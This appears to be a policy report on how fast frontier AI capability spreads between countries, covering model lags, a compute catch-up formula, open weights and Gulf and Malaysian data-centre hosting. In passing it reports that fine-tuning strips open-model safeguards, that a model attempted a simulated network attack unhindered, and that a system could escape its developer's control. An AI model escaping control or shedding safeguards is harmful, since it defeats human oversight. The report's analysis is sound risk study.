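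The gap in scores between two countries' models can be small even when one country is far behind in time. Stanford HAI's annual survey found that only 2.7% separated the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, 2026). On a test where every good model scores around 95%, a model from last year would be just as close to the best one.

Several analysts said that China had caught up when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported predictions that the gap could narrow to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with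 U.S*. People who compared web pages built by different models preferred Kimi K3's to those of every American rival. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models scored close to 90%.

Skill at breaking into computers matters more for cross-border risks than skill at web design. The British and American government institutes tested this skill together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), giving models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network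 had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

| Measure | Followers tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| General index, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Five subject areas, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| General judgement, July 2026 (thezvi) | Kimi K3 | 4–6 months |

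Two further estimates of the lag in cyber skills agree quite well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The newest figure of any kind is shorter, with EconoTimes reporting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model on one index, though it was still well behind the leaders on another. Four to eight months seems a fair summary of the lag for the best Chinese developers.

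The lag may soon grow. Moonshot has usually released a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That access matters because Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports. Going from a release every six months to one every 12 would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, so the slower schedule alone would add about three months to its average lag.

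### A formula for the delay

These lags describe companies with thousands of good chips. A simple formula gives an idea of how long other developers would need.

Suppose a frontier developer uses C operations to reach some capability today. Training methods improve, so the compute needed for that same capability falls by a factor of a each year and is C / aᵗ after t years. A follower can put a share s of the frontier compute into a run today, and its compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it has s × C × gᵗ. It reaches the capability when the two amounts are equal:

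s × C × gᵗ = C / aᵗ

C cancels, which leaves (a × g)ᵗ = 1/s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(1/s) / ln(a × g)

With s = 0.1, a = 3 and g = 2.5, this is 2.30 / 2.01, or about 1.1 years.

g is the easier value to check. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In Epoch AI's tables, Moonshot's Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations in July 2025 and its Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ about six and a half months later, which is also roughly 3.3-fold a year. A value of 2.5 is a little lower, which is reasonable for a follower that has trouble buying chips.

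The value of a is much harder to pin down. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 and scored 126. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with about a ninth of the compute, a threefold fall per year. But if the comparison starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024 on an estimated 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, the fall is almost 30-fold per year. Compute also varies widely between models released close together. Grok 3 came out a month after DeepSeek-R1 and got about the same score with nearly 90 times as much compute. So a = 3 is at the cautious end of the range these data support.

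The next table applies the formula to GPT-6 Astra, which used chips equivalent to 200,000 to 300,000 H100s. The table assumes the follower's run lasts as long as Astra's.

| Follower's chips (H100-equivalents) | s | a = 3, g = 2.5 | a = 3, no growth in compute | a = 30, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000–150,000 | 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 20,000–30,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |
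| 2,000–3,000 | 0.01 | 2.3 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 200–300 | 0.001 | 3.4 years | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

With today's methods, 200 to 300 H100s (the bottom row) would take well over a century to repeat Astra's run. But a competent developer that started with that many and kept expanding might match Astra's abilities before the end of the decade. Many of the 24 countries with training-grade chips for rent presumably have at least a few hundred.

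Moonshot's record allows a rough test of the formula. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Moonshot's latest model had used about 1/22 of GPT-5's estimated compute. With a = 3 and g = 2.5, the formula predicts that Moonshot would need 18 months to match GPT-5, but Kimi K2.6 matched it in eight and a half. If g is 2.5, a would have to be about 33 to fit that result. This is only one case, and Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative, but it suggests that good followers move faster than the cautious version of the formula predicts.

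Part of the reason is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The follower then doesn't have to work out everything the leader did, and the formula has no term for that. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why it does so much worse on cyber tests than on other tests. American developers are now trying to block distillation. If they succeed, the formula's longer delays become more realistic.

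Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The formula covers only the final run, so it ignores the experiments a developer needs to find a recipe that works. It also assumes that the follower has skilled staff and wants to spend its chips on one large model. A ministry that uses its 3,000 chips to run hospital chatbots, for example, will never train such a model.

The formula also gives the time to reach a fixed capability, but the frontier moves in the meantime. Followers catch up with the frontier itself only if their compute grows faster than the leaders'. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and a follower's compute grows 2.5-fold, a share of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0125 in three years, and the delay lengthens from 1.1 years to 2.2. If the largest runs instead only double each year, the share rises to almost 0.2 over the same period and the delay shortens to about ten months.

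### What open weights change

A country doesn't need to train a model that it can download. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, with a few more needed for working space. That is five or six ordinary AI servers, whereas OpenAI used a hundred thousand chips to train Astra. Smaller models need far less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models released up to a year earlier.

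Such models can already do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards inside an open model are little help, because anyone with the weights can remove them by retraining the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the British institute that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes.

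In the formula for world risk, publishing a model's weights gives a positive pᵢ to countries that could never have trained it. Those countries don't become links, since they had no say in whether the model was built. Their risk comes from a decision made in Beijing, Paris or Seattle. Each of the few links therefore matters more, because a government that allows the release of dangerous weights in effect makes that choice for every country.

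A country that downloads a model's weights gets much less than the developer has. Gomes points out that a country which can run someone else's model cheaply has not gained the ability to train one or align it with its own needs. Developers usually keep their training code secret too, as they did for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Although 35 chips can run a copy of Kimi, they can't run the thousands of copies that a large cyber campaign or an automated research programme might use. A country that relies on downloads is therefore always some months behind and depends on a foreign company to keep publishing.

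### Whether a delay is worth having

Limits on who can host or train frontier models may look futile if capability spreads this quickly. Chinese developers got within months of the frontier despite years of export controls, and the threefold annual fall in training costs alone would bring a given capability within reach of a tenfold smaller budget in about two years. Gomes adds that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing users who can't get a model or chips officially towards smugglers, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can check what they do. The large number of smuggled chips in China supports this argument. Open models also help defenders. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used some to fight off the July 2026 intrusion into its systems.

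Gomes's evidence is strongest against restrictions on using existing models. It is less relevant to limits on training new ones, because training needs so many chips that it is much harder to hide. The reports from Moonshot also count against the claim that restrictions are futile, since the company apparently expects losing foreign computing power to double the time between its models.

The case for delay is that later dangers are often smaller. If the best closed models are six months ahead of open models at finding software flaws, their owners have six months to find and repair flaws before open models can exploit them. The Firefox result shows a limit to this, because a repair protects users only once they install it. Delay also reduces the total time at risk, because a careless host adds no danger until it can train such a model.

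How much a limit on compute can achieve depends on which systems are dangerous. If the danger comes only from the newest systems, for example because one with abilities nobody has seen before escapes its developer's control, then only countries at the frontier can cause it. So far that means the United States, with China close behind, and the list could stay short for a long time. If the danger starts at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen, the list grows every year. In that case, completely freezing a follower's compute would lengthen its delay in reaching that level from 1.1 to 2.1 years if it has a tenth of the frontier's compute, and from 2.3 to 4.2 years if it has a hundredth. The freeze would not stop the first developer to reach that level from publishing the weights.

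## Case studies of new hosts: the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

A country without a frontier developer can acquire the hardware for a frontier run in a few years if foreign companies build the data centres and supply the chips. Malaysia has already done so, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is close to doing so, and Saudi Arabia has announced plans on a similar scale. Whether these countries add to weakest-link risk depends mainly on who controls the hardware and whether they would keep control in a dispute.

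### How the UAE got its chips

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and several American companies would help run it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers could use its computing power. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, in which chips or computing time reach users the United States wants to exclude. The two governments also agreed to improve know-your-customer checks, in which an operator verifies who is renting its machines.

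In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Those data centres belong to Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A week after the visit, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster that would be the first Stargate site outside the United States.

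| Role at Stargate UAE | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Host | UAE |
| Builder | Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company |
| Chip owner | Probably G42 |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Main user | OpenAI |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia |

The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) identifies the builder, and *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, identifies the operators. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips. If so, American companies run hardware that an Emirati company owns. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so a commercial dispute over the site could quickly become a dispute between governments.

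The chips needed an American licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). A Reuters report carried by KFGO put the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion.

A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the licence was a small start, covering about 7% of Stargate UAE. Still, 35,000 chips is a lot by most countries' standards. OpenAI used about 100,000 chips of the same generation to train GPT-6 Astra, and 35,000 could repeat that run in six to nine months if they were used for nothing else.

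The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said officials would monitor compliance. The department did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute urged it to, and suggested that public standards should cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. Such standards would help keep chips and models away from outsiders, but they would not affect how carefully an approved developer trains a model, which is the main concern with weakest-link risk.

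### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exempted a list of approved recipients in the UAE from the licence requirement. The list, published in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), includes G42, its affiliate Core42, and UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces. It also covers American companies and their subsidiaries. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

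*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters using the exemption to check that the buyer and every end user are on the list. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify automatically, and the usual bans on certain users and purposes still apply. It is less clear how "end user" applies when a customer only rents computing time over the internet.

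G42 and Core42 also have to "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again for approval. If this means incorporating in the United States, it would give Washington jurisdiction over them based on nationality, much as it has over Oracle. But Sheikh Tahnoun could remain in control, and the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati staff could keep them running whatever an American court ordered.

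The exemption for government agencies may matter more in the long run. Under the original agreement, the UAE would get most of its access to frontier hardware through American companies. Ministries can now legally buy chips without an American operator, which gives the Emirati state a way to build up its own computing power. There is no sign that any ministry plans to train a frontier model, and a ministry would have to compete with other buyers for scarce chips.

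### Whether the first phase is running

The first 200 megawatts of the UAE site had probably not started operating by early December 2026, although the evidence is thin. The National reported in December 2025 that this phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 still expected it to start in 2026, without giving a date. Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November, lists the site as under construction with no operating capacity. There seems to be no later public report that the phase has started.

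Epoch AI projects that the two buildings of the first phase will be running on 1 December 2026. It based that date on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates, which by November 2025 was due in December 2026 after a delay of more than a year. In a satellite image from that November, the first-phase buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected both to finish at about the same time. That image is still the newest on Epoch AI's page and predates the war with Iran, so the projection doesn't allow for wartime delays.

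| Stage of Stargate UAE | Projected date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| Full cluster | January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion |

The first phase alone would have about as much computing power as OpenAI used for Astra. It would make the UAE the third country, after the United States and Malaysia, known to have a site with more than 200,000 H100-equivalents.

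The January 2028 date is less certain. It assumes that eight more buildings went up at about the pace of the first two, which took roughly 18 months, with construction starting at intervals from December 2025. The November 2025 image showed no clear sign of these eight. If none had been started by December 2026, the full gigawatt could not be ready before about June 2028 at that pace.

Whether a gigawatt will be enough by then depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. If they double in size every year, a frontier run in January 2028 would need 500,000 to 750,000 H100-equivalents, well within the full cluster's capacity. If they grow fivefold a year, the run would need 1.7 to 2.6 million, and the cluster would be only just large enough.

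### Iranian strikes and the redesign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to The Straits Times, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud data centres without large numbers of AI chips, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

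The UAE is now revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. It would probably spread most of the 5 gigawatts over a network of sites around the country instead of building one campus of ten square miles. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster is expected to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

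Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not scare the Gulf off AI. He notes that air defences stopped about 95% of incoming weapons. Up to 6 May, 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones got through. He concludes that defending AI data centres is feasible.

That record is less reassuring for a single large site. About 5.4% of the weapons got through. If Iran aimed 20 at one data centre and each independently had the same chance of getting through, the probability of at least one hit would be about 67%. A hit on a cooling plant or substation could stop a training run for weeks without destroying many chips. Dispersal reduces the loss from each hit, which is presumably why the planners want it.

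Iran can therefore interrupt a run in Abu Dhabi, as the other countries involved can. But unlike a refused permit, an attack does not depend on whether the run is dangerous, so it is a poor substitute for a safety check. The threat of attack might even make things worse by giving developers a reason to finish quickly and hosts a reason to move their computing power underground, where outsiders would find it harder to watch. For example, satellite estimates based on visible cooling equipment may work less well on a data centre inside a mountain.

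The dispersed sites would be under one government, so they would still count as one host. The UAE could use several of them for the same training run if the connections between them are fast enough.

### Gulf money

The Gulf states also invest in the companies that use these data centres. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites a reported $300 billion in total Gulf investment in AI, and puts annual investment at tens of billions of dollars. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar together hold more than $5 trillion. Lee (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, that funds in the region were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion.

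Total capital spending on AI may soon pass $1 trillion a year, so Gulf money probably accounts for a few per cent of it, but that money can still matter a lot to a particular company. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company would seek some of the $100 billion or more available in the Middle East, despite his reservations about enriching "dictators".

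Epoch AI suggests that the search for capital is one reason the data centres are in the Gulf. It doubts the other reasons. The Gulf has only about 2% of world output, and Amelia Michael of the research group GovAI finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States and that local workers are scarce. Soliman, by contrast, describes Gulf energy as the cheapest and most abundant in the world. The disagreement may not matter much for AI, because by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000.

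Soliman also cites the region's location as an advantage. A signal's round trip between the Gulf and South Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast. The shorter delay helps a company that answers customers' questions but makes almost no difference to training. The Gulf sites may therefore mostly serve customers, and OpenAI's announcement emphasises services for the UAE and its neighbours. The same chips can do either job, so their owners could switch them to training later.

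If developers build in the Gulf partly to please investors, those investors have some influence over where the hardware goes, even if they have no say in how a model is trained. A fund could, for example, make its next investment conditional on the developer installing more chips in Abu Dhabi. No public evidence shows Gulf investors asking a laboratory to change its safety practices.

### Saudi Arabia

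Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and said in November 2025 that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day it received a licence for up to 35,000 chips, about 6% of the planned purchase.

Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) would be the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt Humain data centre. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, filling it would take about 250,000 chips, seven times what the licence allows. With Blackwell chips, the finished site would have 500,000 to 750,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than two runs of Astra's size at once. Another potential supplier, AMD, is also American, and has committed chips to Humain that could use up to a gigawatt by 2030.

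Saudi Arabia did not get the treatment that the UAE received in July 2026. As Freifeld points out, it is outside the favoured group of countries, so large chip orders still need licences. American officials can refuse any batch or attach conditions to it. The Saudi timetable therefore depends on their decisions, and the 500 megawatts should be treated as a plan until the chips are installed.

Saudi Arabia's arrangement with xAI resembles Stargate UAE. In both, a local company controlled by the state or the ruling family supplies the site, and an American developer uses it and brings the knowledge. The main difference is that Stargate UAE is further along, with two buildings close to completion. Saudi Arabia has a smaller known allocation of chips relative to its plans and less favourable export terms.

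### Malaysia

Malaysia became a possible host without a summit or a special agreement. The DayOne site at Nusajaya has more than twice the computing power that Stargate UAE should have when its first phase opens. The Nusajaya site's Singaporean owner rents out space, and Malaysia mostly acts as a landlord. Foreign companies bring or rent the chips, and foreign developers decide how to use them.

Who rents the chips matters more in Malaysia than in the Gulf. Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's best chips have generally been able to rent them in other countries, and Moonshot relied on chips abroad to develop Kimi K3. How much of that work, if any, took place in Malaysia isn't public. But Malaysia has hundreds of thousands of chips and a large rental market, so it is an obvious place for such a developer to look.

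American rules are also looser for Malaysia than for the Gulf. According to the July 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for advanced chips only for certain groups of countries, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Malaysia is in none of those groups, so a Singaporean or Malaysian company could import Nvidia chips for use there without a licence. Malaysia, the new host with the most hardware, therefore had the least American supervision of its purchases. The November 2026 rule on remote access may close part of this gap if operators know who their customers really are.

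Epoch AI's customs-based estimates may overstate how many chips stay in a country like Malaysia. If a trader imports a thousand servers and ships half of them on to China under false papers, the records may show 500 too many in Malaysia and 500 too few in China. Satellite images are a partial check, but they can't show who is using a data centre that is running normally.

Epoch AI estimates that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, more than Nusajaya has in total. The estimate covers all smuggling routes, so it doesn't show how many went through Malaysia. It also has a wide uncertainty range because smugglers don't publicly report their shipments.

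Smuggling and renting have different effects on the number of links. Smuggled chips leave the intermediate country and add to what Chinese developers can do at home, where no other government can stop them. Rented chips stay in Malaysia, which can cut off the power or change the rules, so renting gives Washington more ways to intervene. But renting also gives a Chinese developer access to large, well-run clusters, which may be more useful for training than the same number of chips smuggled in small batches.

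### The three tests today

A country counts as a separate link if it can reach dangerous capability, makes its own decision and has a safety standard that differs from the others'.

| Country | Enough hardware on one site for a run like Astra's? | Could it get a run done alone? | Whose practices would apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Probably not yet, but very soon | No, it depends on American operators and chips | Mainly OpenAI's |
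| Saudi Arabia | Probably not | No, it needs American licences and a foreign developer | Mainly xAI's |
| Malaysia | Yes, if one tenant can use enough of it | No, it has no frontier developer | The tenant's |

On present evidence, none of the three countries is an independent link. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, OpenAI would still make the technical decisions, the American government could still order it to stop, and the UAE could also stop the run. Moving the run would add to world risk only if the Abu Dhabi site were less secure or allowed OpenAI to do more runs.

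Malaysia is the hardest to classify because it can't start a frontier run but can let one happen that other governments would like to prevent. If a Chinese developer wanted to train a dangerous model, Beijing didn't object, and the developer couldn't gather enough good chips at home, Malaysia's decision to rent or refuse computing power could determine whether the run takes place. China has plenty of chips in total, so a refusal would more likely delay the run than prevent it. Moonshot expects similar delays to its own models if it loses computing power abroad.

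If the same developer could rent computing capacity in Indonesia or elsewhere, a refusal by Malaysia would achieve little, and the most permissive host country would set the terms. This is closer to a weakest-link problem than anything in the Gulf, where American companies have planned the largest sites for their own use.

### Seizure, a new partner, or a home-grown model

These answers could change if a host government decided that it no longer wanted the current arrangement.

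A host that seized a data centre would get the hardware and probably some local staff, but not the American operators' software. The UAE would be best placed to use the site because it has its own developers, although they are well behind the frontier. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would have to recruit most of a team.

The value of a seized site would also fall quickly if Nvidia stopped supplying the host. Stargate UAE at its full gigawatt in January 2028, for example, would remain large enough for a frontier run for another year and a half to two years if such runs double in size every year. If they grow fivefold a year, it might be too small within months. Broken chips would shorten both periods. However, better training methods would eventually allow the seized machines to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability.

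A host might be able to get a frontier model without training one. If OpenAI serves its best model from Abu Dhabi, machines there must hold a copy of the weights, at least while the model is in use. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at one byte per parameter, takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Encryption and good security make copying much harder, but the host's police could enter the building and its intelligence service could pressure the staff. With a stolen model, a country could pass the capability test overnight, even if it couldn't train such a model itself. That risk exists wherever a developer keeps its weights, so the number of countries where it serves its best model matters even if it trains that model only at home.

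Changing partners would be easier in Malaysia than in the Gulf. Landlords routinely change tenants, so a Malaysian site could go from an American customer to a Chinese one without a seizure or diplomatic crisis. In the UAE, a new foreign laboratory would normally need American approval to use chips imported under the July rule. A French developer might get that approval, but a Chinese one almost certainly wouldn't. If the UAE let a Chinese developer in anyway, it would risk its supply of new chips.

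Huawei, already short of chips for its Chinese customers, would be a poor replacement. The UAE has also shown that it will give up Chinese partners for better hardware. A 2024 deal with Microsoft required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. Soliman quotes the UAE's ambassador in Washington saying in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech". An ambassador would be expected to say this, but for now it is also in the UAE's interest to rely on American technology.

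A host that trained its own frontier model would become a full link, because it would have the capability, decide for itself, and have no ties to American safety practices. The UAE is the most likely of the three to try. Its government can buy chips without a licence, it has money, and its developers already train models. If it put a tenth of a frontier run's computing power into one model and expanded steadily, it would reach today's frontier capability in about 1.1 years, according to the cautious version of the delay formula. This estimate is optimistic for a newcomer, since the UAE would first have to attract the staff.

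Some invented probabilities illustrate how much these possibilities might matter. If the United States and China each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the world's risk is 4.0%. Suppose a new host has a 5% chance of taking over a site or training its own frontier model, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. It then has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, which raises the world's risk to 4.4%. Three such hosts would raise it to 5.4%. So a country that isn't a link today can still add to the total, though by much less than a careless host that is already training.

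### American control or new risks?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the deals spread American control. The Middle East Institute's memo describes how American laboratories could expand abroad in an environment approved by the US government, while the Gulf stays tied to American technology. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States can ask for concessions because only it can currently supply high-end chips at scale. The Commerce Department takes a similar view in its statements. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the July change will strengthen AI security. His support is not strong evidence, because Core42 benefits directly from the change.

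The concessions the UAE has already made are better evidence for this side. It agreed to cut AI ties with China and accepted American operators at its largest site. BIS announced that the UAE had also reaffirmed its promise to match its data-centre investments at home with investments in the United States. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, which makes it easier to check whether chips are where they should be. A diverted shipment would also be hard to hide at a gigawatt campus full of American staff.

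Critics worry most about diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the July rule gives G42 easy access to chips despite reported concerns about technology reaching China. She also said that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, which raises the question of whether security was the only consideration. Freifeld reports that earlier licences for G42 were controversial within the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that the new regime leaves no room for that debate.

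CEPA adds that BIS, the agency responsible for enforcement, is short of staff and money. BIS expects the July rule to bring about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which will reduce its paperwork but also its chances to ask questions before a sale. Exporters still have to keep records, but an agency with few inspectors will usually read them after the goods have left.

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) complain that it is unclear what the United States got in exchange for relaxing its controls. This seems a fair criticism of the July rule in particular. The UAE had already made its main promises in May 2025, so Washington gave up some future leverage for a commitment the UAE was only repeating.

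The United States and the UAE could each coerce the other. The United States can threaten to stop chip deliveries, and the UAE can threaten a site that American companies need or withhold money from their next financing round. The United States has more leverage while Stargate UAE is small and waiting for chips. That advantage will shrink once the UAE has two million H100-equivalents that work without further deliveries, especially if OpenAI has come to rely on them. The security conditions would therefore be easiest to tighten before the later buildings receive their hardware.

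Both sides assume something about what the Gulf would do without American chips. Supporters of sales often say that a refusal would push the region towards China. But if Lawfare is right that China can't supply enough good chips, a refusal today would leave the Gulf with very little frontier hardware from anyone, which would be the safest outcome for weakest-link risk. If China could supply them, the threat of refusal would give the US much less leverage. Growth in Huawei's output therefore strengthens the argument for selling but weakens the leverage that selling is supposed to provide.

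In the invented example, the new host had a 5% chance of becoming an independent link if it got American chips. Selling the chips reduces world risk only if that chance would be higher without them. For the next year or two it would probably be lower, perhaps 1% or 2%, because the host would have so few chips to train on. By 2030, if Huawei reaches the top of Epoch AI's projections and exports much of its output, a host that the United States turned away in 2026 might be able to equip a frontier site with no American company inside it.

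The Gulf will probably not be a large part of the industry. Soliman counts 8–10 gigawatts of planned capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but Epoch AI doubts that the region was going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, even before the war. But a small share is enough to host a frontier training run. The decisions about Malaysia's much larger existing site have attracted far less public debate.

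## The safety rules that bind developers in each host country

Most AI safety rules apply to the developer or the product, wherever the data centre is. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, California's safety law would still apply to the company, and so would the European Union's rules if OpenAI sold the model in Europe. The host country's own rules matter most when the developer's home country imposes few requirements and the developer doesn't need to sell in a strictly regulated market.

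A government's written rules can also differ a lot from what it enforces. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare AI policy in seven countries and the EU, and score only what each provides on paper. They point out that a voluntary framework can be more detailed than a binding law and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

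The table compares the rules for a frontier developer in December 2026. The entries for China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia describe rules published by the end of 2025, so they are less certain than the others.

| Jurisdiction | Duty to assess catastrophic risk? | Does it apply before release? | Can the state stop a run under AI law? | Who inspects? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
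| United States (federal) | No binding duty | Voluntary review, up to 30 days before release | No | Federal agencies, by agreement | None published |
| California | Yes, for large developers | Yes, including internal use | No | No routine inspector | $1 million per violation |
| EU, including France | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | No, but the Commission can restrict sale | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
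| China | No specific duty | Security assessment before public launch | No specific power | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| UAE | No | No | No | No AI safety inspector | None specific to AI safety |
| Saudi Arabia | No, voluntary principles only | No | No | No AI safety inspector | None specific to AI safety |
| Malaysia | No, voluntary guidelines only | No | No | No AI safety inspector | None specific to AI safety |

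Any of these governments could stop a training run by other means, such as using emergency powers or cutting off the electricity. But no official in any of them has the job of checking a frontier run for catastrophic risk before it starts.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the main binding law on catastrophic AI risk in the United States. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly ten times that many. The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

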